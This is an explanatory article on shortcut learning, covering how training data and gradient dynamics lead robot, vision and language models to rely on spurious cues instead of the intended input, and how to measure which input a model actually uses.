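# Designing training data so that a model relies on the intended input

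## What does it mean for a model to rely on one part of its input?

Most machine-learning models receive their input in several parts. A chatbot gets a system instruction, perhaps some worked examples, a retrieved document and the user's question. A vision-language model gets an image and text. A vision-language-action model, which controls a robot, gets camera images and a written or spoken instruction, and produces movements. Designers usually know which part of the input should determine which aspect of the output. For the robot, the instruction should determine which object it picks up, and the image should determine where the gripper goes. But ordinary training only rewards outputs that match the training examples, so when two parts of the input both predict the right output, a model can match the examples by using either one.

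Researchers call the unwanted outcome shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to harder conditions, such as the real world.

### A robot with two tasks

A lab might train a robot arm to lift either a cup or a spoon from a table, whichever the instruction names. Suppose someone moved the camera between recording sessions, so that all the cup demonstrations (recorded expert trajectories) were filmed from the left and all the spoon demonstrations from the right. Two rules would then fit every recording. The robot could pick the object that the instruction names, or it could pick the cup when the view is from the left and the spoon when it is from the right.

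An input channel is one source of information in the input, such as the instruction or the image. The intended channel is the one the designers want the model to base its answer on, here the instruction. A cue is any other feature of the input that happens to predict the answer in the training data, here the camera angle. A robot that chooses its object by the camera angle has learned a shortcut, a rule that uses the cue in place of the intended channel. The shortcut fails on conflict examples, where the cue and the intended channel indicate different answers, such as "Lift the spoon" seen from the left.

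This happens with real robots. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on two batches of recordings, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with swapped pairings.

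The robot has to see the cup to grasp it, so the goal can't be for it to use the instruction and ignore the image. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the image into the visual information that the task requires and the irrelevant cue. The intended policy (a policy is the robot's rule for turning inputs into actions) uses the required visual information together with the instruction, while the shortcut policy uses the cue in place of the instruction. Both policies use the image, so we can't tell which one a robot has from the fact that it uses its camera.

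We can tell them apart by measuring reliance, which is how far the output changes when one channel changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. For example, we can keep the left-hand image, swap "cup" for "spoon" in the instruction, and see whether the arm goes somewhere else. Gerigk and colleagues apply a version of this test to the network's internal representation of the action. They measure how far it moves between the two instructions for every image, and between the two camera angles under a fixed instruction.

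### Informative, sufficient, necessary

Reliance is a property of a trained model, unlike three properties of the data and the task that people often confuse. A channel is informative if knowing it improves a guess at the right answer. It is sufficient if it determines the right answer on its own. It is necessary for a high score if no policy can score well without it.

In the lab's recordings, the instruction is informative and sufficient for choosing the object, but it is not necessary, because the camera angle also identifies the object. Checking that every recording has a correct instruction confirms that the instruction is informative, but the robot may still be able to choose the right object without it.

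The difference shows up clearly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a small robot policy with and without its language input. In the suite called LIBERO-Goal all ten tasks share the same scene, and there the loss of language cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a robot would get by picking one of ten tasks at random. In the other three suites, where the scene mostly gives the task away, it cost at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of fifty two-armed tasks with a recognisable scene for each, the policy without language did slightly better, at 78.5% against 75.8% on uncluttered scenes. (Chen and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so that small gain may be noise. The collapse on LIBERO-Goal is not.)

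*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a much larger model. On LIBERO-Goal, the model's success rate was 9.8% without the instruction and 97.4% with it. On the suite that varies the objects, the rate was 99.6% without the instruction and 98.8% with it. Every suite came with proper instructions, but the model needed them only on LIBERO-Goal.

### Counting the bits

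Information theory puts numbers on this. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits: a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a quantity X whose values x occur with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Conditional entropy, H(A | Z), is the average uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty that a second channel brings. Write A for the right choice of object, T for the instruction and Z for the camera angle:

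I(A; T | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, T).

In words, it is how many bits the instruction tells about the answer to someone who already knows the camera angle.

Suppose that both tasks are equally common, and that camera angle and instruction agree in 95% of the recordings, with the exceptions spread evenly over the two tasks. Someone who sees a left-hand view then expects the cup with probability 0.95. The remaining uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, and the instruction removes all of it. The same sum for other rates of agreement gives this:

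| Cue and instruction agree in | Conflict examples per 1,000 | The instruction alone tells | The instruction adds, once the cue is known | A policy that reads only the cue scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| 95% | 50 | 1 bit | about 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 50% | 500 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |

The third column is constant because the instruction is equally informative in all three datasets. The datasets differ in how much of that information the cue also supplies. At 50% agreement, every camera angle occurs equally often with every task, which is a balanced crossed design, so the cue gives no information about the task. Reducing agreement below 50% does not help, because at 5% the camera angle predicts the task as well as it did at 95%, but with the pairing reversed.

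About three quarters of the 0.29 bits that a policy can gain by reading the instruction (about 0.22 bits) come from the 5% of recordings in which the cue and the instruction conflict.

### What a policy loses by ignoring the instruction

Real images and instructions are more varied than two camera angles and two nouns. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived an inequality that covers the general case. They observe that in robot datasets, one recording contains many frames but a single instruction, and frames from different tasks seldom look alike, so the image nearly determines the instruction. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably about opening or closing it. Let V be the whole image, A now the robot's action, and ε a small number such that H(T | V) ≤ ε.

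Conditional mutual information can be written from either end:

I(A; T | V) = H(A | V) − H(A | V, T) = H(T | V) − H(T | V, A).

The last term cannot be negative, so the whole quantity is at most H(T | V), and therefore at most ε. An instruction cannot tell the robot more about the action than there was left to learn about the instruction. Now suppose that training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The lowest loss that any policy can reach is then the conditional entropy of the action given whatever the policy reads, and it follows that

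best loss with image and instruction ≤ best loss with image alone ≤ best loss with image and instruction + ε.

In the two-task case at 95% agreement, the policy that ignores the instruction loses exactly the 0.29 bits that the bound allows, because the movement reveals the task. Where two instructions call for the same movement it loses less. (Many current robot models minimise a squared error instead of a log-likelihood, so the bits don't convert exactly into their training loss.)

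The bound is more restrictive than it first appears because it averages over frames. In a perfectly crossed dataset with 100 frames per recording, the arm might be visibly heading towards one of the objects after the first ten frames. The task is then ambiguous only in those ten, so the instruction adds an average of 0.1 bits per frame instead of 1, even though the whole episode depends on getting those ten frames right. A small gap in training loss can therefore accompany a very large gap in success.

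Lian and colleagues use the same bound and call the effect "information collapse". *APT* (2026), which is about pretraining the component of a robot model that produces the actions, also adopts the analysis. The inequality proves only that a model using vision alone exists and scores almost as well. Some of the conclusions go further, such as Xu and colleagues' claim that the shortcut "causes the final learned model" to be one that uses vision alone.

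Which part of the input a model comes to rely on depends on the network and how it learns, as well as on the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, pairing each task with its own camera angle, and then swapped the pairings. When the angles differed most, π0 attempted the task paired with that camera angle in training in 99% of the swapped episodes, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

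### Two ways to become unnecessary

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, write the added information as a subtraction. In the letters used above,

I(A; T | Z) = I(A; T) − R, where R = I(A; Z) + I(A; T) − I(A; Z, T).

I(A; T) is the information that the instruction provides on its own, and the redundancy R is the part of it that the cue also provides. For the three rows of the table, I(A; T) − R is 1 − 1 = 0, 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 and 1 − 0 = 1.

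The result can reach zero in two ways. Liu and colleagues call the first collinearity, where R grows until it equals all the information the channel provides, as in the lab with the tripod. Their example is a dataset in which each noun always appears with the same verb, so "bowl" is enough to predict a grasp and the robot never needs to read whether the instruction was to pick up the bowl or push it.

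The second route is degeneracy, where the decision never varies. If the lab had recorded only cups, H(A) would be zero, and no channel could carry information about the decision. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so a robot can learn to lift without checking that it is holding anything.

Collinearity and degeneracy need different fixes. To fix collinearity, it is enough to vary the cue while keeping the correct action the same, so the existing labels remain valid. Xing and colleagues, for instance, used an image-generation model to re-create each recording from the other camera's position. Fixing degeneracy takes more work because relabelling successful lifts can't produce the missing behaviour, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp, so someone has to record it.

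Although R is called redundancy, it can be negative. Liu and colleagues note this and restrict themselves to cases where it is not. Suppose the instruction is either "the same again" or "the other one", a lamp shows which object the robot lifted last, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither the instruction nor the lamp alone gives any information about which object to lift, but together they determine it, so R is −1 bit. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) calls this synergy, information that emerges only from two inputs jointly, and separates it from information common to both and information unique to one. The equations in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) give the information a channel adds once the other is known as its unique information plus the synergy, so R is the common information minus the synergy.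 A shortcut that relies on one channel does poorly on a task with a lot of synergy, because no single channel predicts the answer well by itself.

### More of the same data

In the lab where camera angle and instruction always agree, neither the rule that follows the instruction nor the rule that follows the camera makes any errors, whether there are a thousand recordings or a million. The two rules give the same answer on every recording, so collecting more cannot favor one over the other. At 95% agreement, more data does help, because each additional thousand recordings adds about fifty conflict examples, but their share of the data stays at about 5%.

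Adding variety doesn't help either if the feature that varies still identifies the task. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles in a simulated dataset from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero on new pairings of tasks and angles.

A held-out test will not reveal the problem either if it comes from the same recording sessions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that many different predictors reach equivalent held-out performance, and that a training procedure sensitive only to that performance returns an arbitrary one of them. For example, Gerigk and colleagues trained robots in simulation to put a cube on a left or a right mat, with a brown background for every left placement and a white one for every right. On the familiar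 pairings, SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of episodes and π0.5, a successor of π0, in 97%. On swapped pairings, π0.5 went for the mat previously paired with the background every time. SmolVLA never did, but it completed only 5% of those episodes, so it had hardly learned the intended rule.

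## Why do models settle on the easier cue, and how many counterexamples change that?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a model still ends up using one of them. In most experiments, it uses the rule that takes less training to learn, and some models do this even when that rule makes more mistakes than the other.

Models settle on the easier cue because of gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A network learns a feature, meaning any property of the input it could use, early if small weight changes let it use that feature to lower the loss a lot. Once the loss is low, further training changes the weights very little.

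### A model with two features

Logistic regression is small enough to follow by hand. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Take the lab with the cup and the spoon, and write y = +1 for the cup and y = −1 for the spoon. The instruction supplies the intended feature x₁, which is +1 for "cup" and −1 for "spoon". The camera angle supplies the cue x₂, which is +5 from the left and −5 from the right. The cue is bigger because moving a camera changes most of the pixels, while swapping the noun changes one word. The model's output and loss are

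f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, loss = log(1 + e^(−yf)).

The quantity yf, called the margin, is positive when the model is right and large when it is right and confident. Each step of gradient descent adds η·s·yx₁ to w₁ and η·s·yx₂ to w₂, where η is the learning rate and s = 1/(1 + e^(yf)) is the probability the model gives to the wrong object.

Suppose the camera and the instruction always agree. Then yx₁ is always 1 and yx₂ is always 5, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ is always five times w₁. The camera's feature is also five times larger, so the camera contributes 25 times as much to the output as the instruction does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the instruction contributes 0.05 and the camera 1.25 after the first step. If someone now says "spoon" with the camera on the left, the output is −0.05 + 1.25 = 1.2, and the model picks the cup. More training increases both contributions but doesn't change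 their ratio.

That first step also cuts s from 0.5 to 0.21, which makes every later step smaller for both features. The model is 99% confident after just under 40 steps, and by then the intended feature contributes only 0.18. Without the cue, the intended feature would have contributed about 1.3 after the same number of steps.

This is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it described frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They trained a small network on two classes of points that curve around each other. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network almost entirely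 stopped using the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

### Adding conflict examples by hand

Now let the camera disagree with the instruction in 5% of the examples. Write a for the intended feature's contribution to the margin and b for the cue's. The margin is a + b where the two agree and a − b where they conflict, so the conflict examples push b down. While a is still near zero, the pushes on b cancel when

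0.95/(1 + e^b) = 0.05/(1 + e^(−b)),

which gives e^b = 19, or b = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. This is the log-odds of a cue that is right 95% of the time, so the model trusts the cue as much as its record justifies. (In fact a grows slightly in the meantime, and b peaks at about 2.7 within the first 30 steps.)

Every example pushes a up, whether or not the cue agrees. But with most of the loss gone, the push is only about a fifth of what it was at the start. The intended feature catches up when both contributions are ½ ln 37 ≈ 1.81, after about 240 steps. Only then does the model start to get conflict examples right. The same calculation for other shares gives:

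| Conflict examples | Level the cue first heads for | Contribution of each when the intended feature catches up | Steps until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | never | never |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.64 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 1.81 | about 240 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.42 | about 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | ahead from the first step |

When 50% of the examples conflict, the updates to the cue's weight cancel from the start, so the cue never gains any weight. At lower shares, the result depends on when training stops. After 200 steps, the model follows the camera if 5% of the examples conflict and follows the instruction if 10% do.

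### What makes a feature easy

In the worked example, an "easy" cue is a large one. In a real network, how easy a cue is also depends on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

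Testing a network before training can show which features are easiest to extract from it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a single linear layer to try to read the color, shape and texture of objects from the upper layers of untrained image networks. Color was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images where two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks followed the same order, favoring color over shape and shape over texture.

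Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one. They gave a small network one feature that a single linear layer could extract and another that required a parity calculation (whether a count is odd or even). When the parity feature was right 90% of the time and the easy feature 80%, the network still relied more on the easy one.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find the simplest such boundary. In the paper's image test, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles did not change their outputs,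 although one of the four could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In another dataset from Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and dozens of complex features were always right. The networks scored about 95% on test data, as they would using the simple feature alone, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled that feature. Yet the networks' training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

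Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied the two independently and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because even that classifier will make some use of an imperfect cue. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently more available, networks preferred it, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, making one shape bigger was enough to bias ResNet-18, a standard image network, towards it.

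Linear models came out almost unbiased in these experiments, which looks inconsistent with the 1 to 25 above. The explanation is in the data. Hermann and colleagues made each feature wrong at least 10% of the time, so no choice of weights classifies everything correctly, and the loss has a single lowest point. Multiplying a feature by five just divides its best weight by five. Its contribution stays the same, and with enough training the head start disappears. In the worked example without conflicts, both features are always right. The loss then has no lowest point, the weights keep growing, and the head start persists. (The paper also proves that linear networks are unbiased, but in a narrower sense. The function in the proof would still weight these two features 1 to 25.)

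### When the intended feature is always right

Long training on conflict examples can fail to make a model rely on the intended feature, even though 1% of such examples was eventually enough in the table. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their set-up was close to the one above, with an intended feature of size 1 that determines every label and a cue of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. They added 298 inputs of random noise and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes through the data. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

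About 100 of the training examples are conflict examples. Because each has its own pattern of noise, the model can get them right by memorising the patterns and still use the cue for the other 900. Memorising one pattern has little effect on the other examples. For every 298 units it adds to the margin of its own example, it moves the margin of any other up or down by only about √298 ≈ 17.

Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the easier cue to the loss function. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so increasing the margins always lowers it further. When some weighting classifies all the data correctly, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large cue needs only a small weight, so using the cue plus some memorised noise can require smaller weights overall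 than using the intended feature. They prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the intended feature if the cue is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict with the cue.

To fix this, they change the loss so that it no longer rewards large margins. One version adds a penalty proportional to f², which Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed for gradient starvation. Such losses favor equal margins on all examples. In the notation above, a + b and a − b are equal only if b = 0, so a model with equal margins on both kinds of example is not using the cue.

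They tested four such losses on three standard datasets and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and cue. In Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, this accuracy rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to between 75.9% and 80.5%. For hair color in celebrity photos, where gender is the cue, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages of only two runs, but all four losses beat the ordinary one on all three datasets.

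Conflict examples are still necessary with a different loss. If the cue always agrees with the intended feature, every example already has the same margin, a + b, so the penalty shrinks both contributions but leaves their ratio at 1 to 25.

The explanation is also incomplete. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the cue. They showed that as the penalty on f² gets stronger, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would give, which still favors the cue.

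Their formula shows why. If the cluster centers have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, a cluster that holds a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π) in the trained network, where σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters that follow the cue hold 47.5% of the data each, and two that conflict with it hold 2.5% each. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13 to 1. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. So the imbalance in the data affects the model more when the variance within clusters is larger.

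This does not contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues, which assumes the intended feature has exactly the same strength in every example, which makes equal margins possible. Real birds and hair vary, and no feature gives exactly equal margins. Lim and colleagues also measured availability on real photographs with ResNet-18. In their measure, a labelling is more available the more closely it matches the patterns the network learns fastest. On both Waterbirds and the celebrity photos, the labelling the network had learned was more available than the correct one.

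### Counterexamples in language models

Papers on language models usually call conflict examples counterexamples. How easily a language model learns to use a feature during fine-tuning depends on its pretraining. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model may use a weak feature when a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) can find a better one. They predicted a feature's use from how easily a probe can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it, including how often the cue appears without the intended feature. Their experiments supported the prediction, with models needing more counterexamples when the intended feature was harder to extract than the cue.

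People can't always guess which feature is easier for a model to learn. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose. All the code in its training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, and the model learned to tell the two languages apart instead.

Pretraining can also help a model learn more from a few counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, investigated why pretrained language models such as BERT resist misleading cues better than models trained from scratch. They tested the models on judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences are paraphrases. The pretrained models did better because they generalised from the small number of counterexamples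 already in the data. When counterexamples were scarce, they did as badly as models trained from scratch. Training on suitable additional tasks at the same time also helped, mainly by improving generalisation from the few counterexamples.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin in a random place in a different share of the levels. The larger that share, the less often an agent skipped the coin and ran to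 the end.

The number of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that just runs right will bump into many of them. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A script that only moved and jumped to the right did just 3.63 percentage points worse.

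*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere, including places where they had never seen one. The training data had to break the link between the coin and the wall, but it didn't have to cover every position.

### Planted patterns in post-training

More recently, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested the effect of misleading patterns in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. They planted the patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and DPO and KTO, which train it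 on preferences between good and bad answers. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in percent, at each rate.

| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: right answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
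| Document questions: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: the answer is never in the first 30% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: the right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: answers use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

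(Two further instruction tasks had accuracies so close to zero for most models that they show little.)

Most of the changes are small, but this is weak evidence that 90% contamination is often harmless, because several of these patterns never competed with the intended input. A model that learns to put "the" in every solution still has to do the sum, because the word does not help it find the number. The restricted range probably did little damage for the same reason. Shuieh and colleagues kept answers small by adding a step such as "divide it by 20", so the model still had to solve the original problem.

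The large losses came where the pattern let the model use less of the document. Fine-tuned models lost 12 points when they could ignore its first part. They lost 36 points when "no answer" was nearly always right, an example of degeneracy in which the model hardly needed the document.

### Which numbers carry over

No single percentage of counterexamples is enough in every case. In the two-feature model, 5% is enough after 240 steps. In the noisy version by Puli and colleagues, 10% was not enough after 50,000 passes through the data, because the model could memorize the exceptions. The same data can also affect different models differently, as the colored backgrounds did with π0.5 and SmolVLA.

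The number of conflict examples may matter more than their share of the dataset. The proof by Puli and colleagues requires the noise inputs to outnumber the conflict examples by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dataset. If a dataset grows tenfold and conflict examples remain 5% of it, a model of fixed size has ten times as many exceptions to memorise and may lack the capacity. This is a reason to expect more data to help even at a constant share, but the theorem only gives conditions under which the model relies on the easier cue, not the number of conflict examples at which it stops. Large networks can also memorise far more than a linear model with 300 inputs.

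The direction of the effect carries over much better. In the two-feature model, in CoinRun and in the language-model experiments, more counterexamples meant less reliance on the cue. A network's order of preference among features can also carry over, as it did for color, shape and texture between two image architectures. But that order needs checking on the model that will be trained, since pretraining changes which features are easy.

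The practical way to choose the share of counterexamples is to train the same model at several shares and test each version on conflict examples. The highest share is not always the best when the extra examples are synthetic. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real robot recordings with generated versions that had new backgrounds and lighting. Robustness did not rise steadily with the generated share, and too much generated data could make training unstable.

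## How can one tell which input a model is using?

To find out which input a model uses, researchers have to change the input and see what happens to the output. Ordinary test accuracy isn't enough, because the test set usually contains the same cues as the training set. There are several ways to change the input, and each can give misleading results.

### Training a model on part of the input

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing the most common label.

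In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained models on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the hypothesis-only model scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Hypothesis-only models clearly beat that kind of guessing on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them the model beat the best published result, by 86.6% to 80.6%.

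The cue came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The contradicting hypothesis is that she is not taking money for her sticks, and the neutral one is that she sells them to help provide for her family. So the word "not" suggests contradiction, and an added purpose suggests neutral. Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar wording.

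A partial-input baseline like this measures the dataset. It is a separate model trained without the premise, so its score doesn't show what a model trained on both sentences does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested models trained on both sentences directly. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise places her in a green field and the edited one places her in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

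One way to tell whether a model uses the premise is to edit the premise and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. A model that read only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit. "Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't" applies this test to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it on full premise-hypothesis pairs. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, which is good evidence that it used the premise. But the "They Don't" in the title is too strong, because accuracy was only 42% on pairs that the edit turned from neutral to entailment.

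A baseline that scores at chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a planted cue made of two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Three of the nine possible combinations stand for each label, so neither word alone reveals the label. Both partial-input baselines stay at chance, while a model that reads both sentences can score 100% without doing inference. This is synergy, as with the lamp and "the other one", but here it is between the two words of the cue.

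### Taking an input away

Researchers can also withhold an input from a trained model. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, to answer questions about video frames of gallbladder operations, then tested it without the images. Its score on questions about what an instrument was doing fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. These questions name the instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?", and each instrument has its usual uses, so the text alone can suggest the answer.

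They also wrote versions without the names, which refer to "the tool" and identify it by a red box, an arrow, its position or a phrase such as "used by the operator's right hand". The same model scored 29.7 on these, even though it had the image again. By contrast, on questions that ask for one anatomical structure by its relation to another, the model scored higher with the image and no names (20.3) than with the names and no image (11.1).

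The drop to 29.7 may exaggerate the model's reliance on names. The model had trained only on questions that contained names, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar wording of questions about "the tool".

Removing a whole channel has the same problem. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on full inputs has never seen an input with a part missing, so unfamiliarity could explain its behavior on such an input. If the score stays the same without the channel, the model didn't need the channel to get it. A drop is less informative, because it could come from the model's reliance on the channel or from the unfamiliarity of the incomplete input.

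A model that keeps its score when a channel is removed may still use that channel when it is present. For example, it could use the image when there is one and answer from the question alone when there isn't. A model can also keep part of its score by giving the same answer every time. If half the right answers are "no", always answering "no" scores 50%, and if the right option always comes third in a list, always picking the third scores 100%. The baseline for comparison is therefore the score of the best constant answer.

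Vision-language models usually answer even when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a frontier model got three quarters of its answers right without an image. In the paper's own tests, ten base models treated blank or unrelated images as real evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. Training the models to decline stopped this completely for blank images. But the trained models still sometimes answered from a genuine image of the right kind that belonged to another question, so testing with blank images alone would have overstated how reliably they declined.

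Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models described images they had never received, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images.

### Swapping in a part from another example

Shuffling leaves each part of the input looking like normal data, but the parts no longer match. Elazar and colleagues take a premise-hypothesis pair that the model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replace the premise with a random one from the same data. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. The model's attentiveness to the premise is the share of its answers that change. The researchers checked 50 swapped examples by hand from each of ten datasets, and 92% to 100% of each set needed a new answer.

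One study found that reliance on partial inputs depended mainly on the dataset. It also found that GPT-3 became less attentive as its prompt included more worked examples, even while its test accuracy improved.

The test works only for tasks where mismatched parts have a known right answer. It is also easy to pass, because a model could answer "neutral" when one sentence is about a dog and the other about a train, and still be poor at judging related sentences.

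In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared swapped images with blank ones. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two possible answers) in percent, with chance at 50%.

| Direction | Right image | Gray blank | Random noise | Real image from another question |
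|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Front or back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 45.7 |

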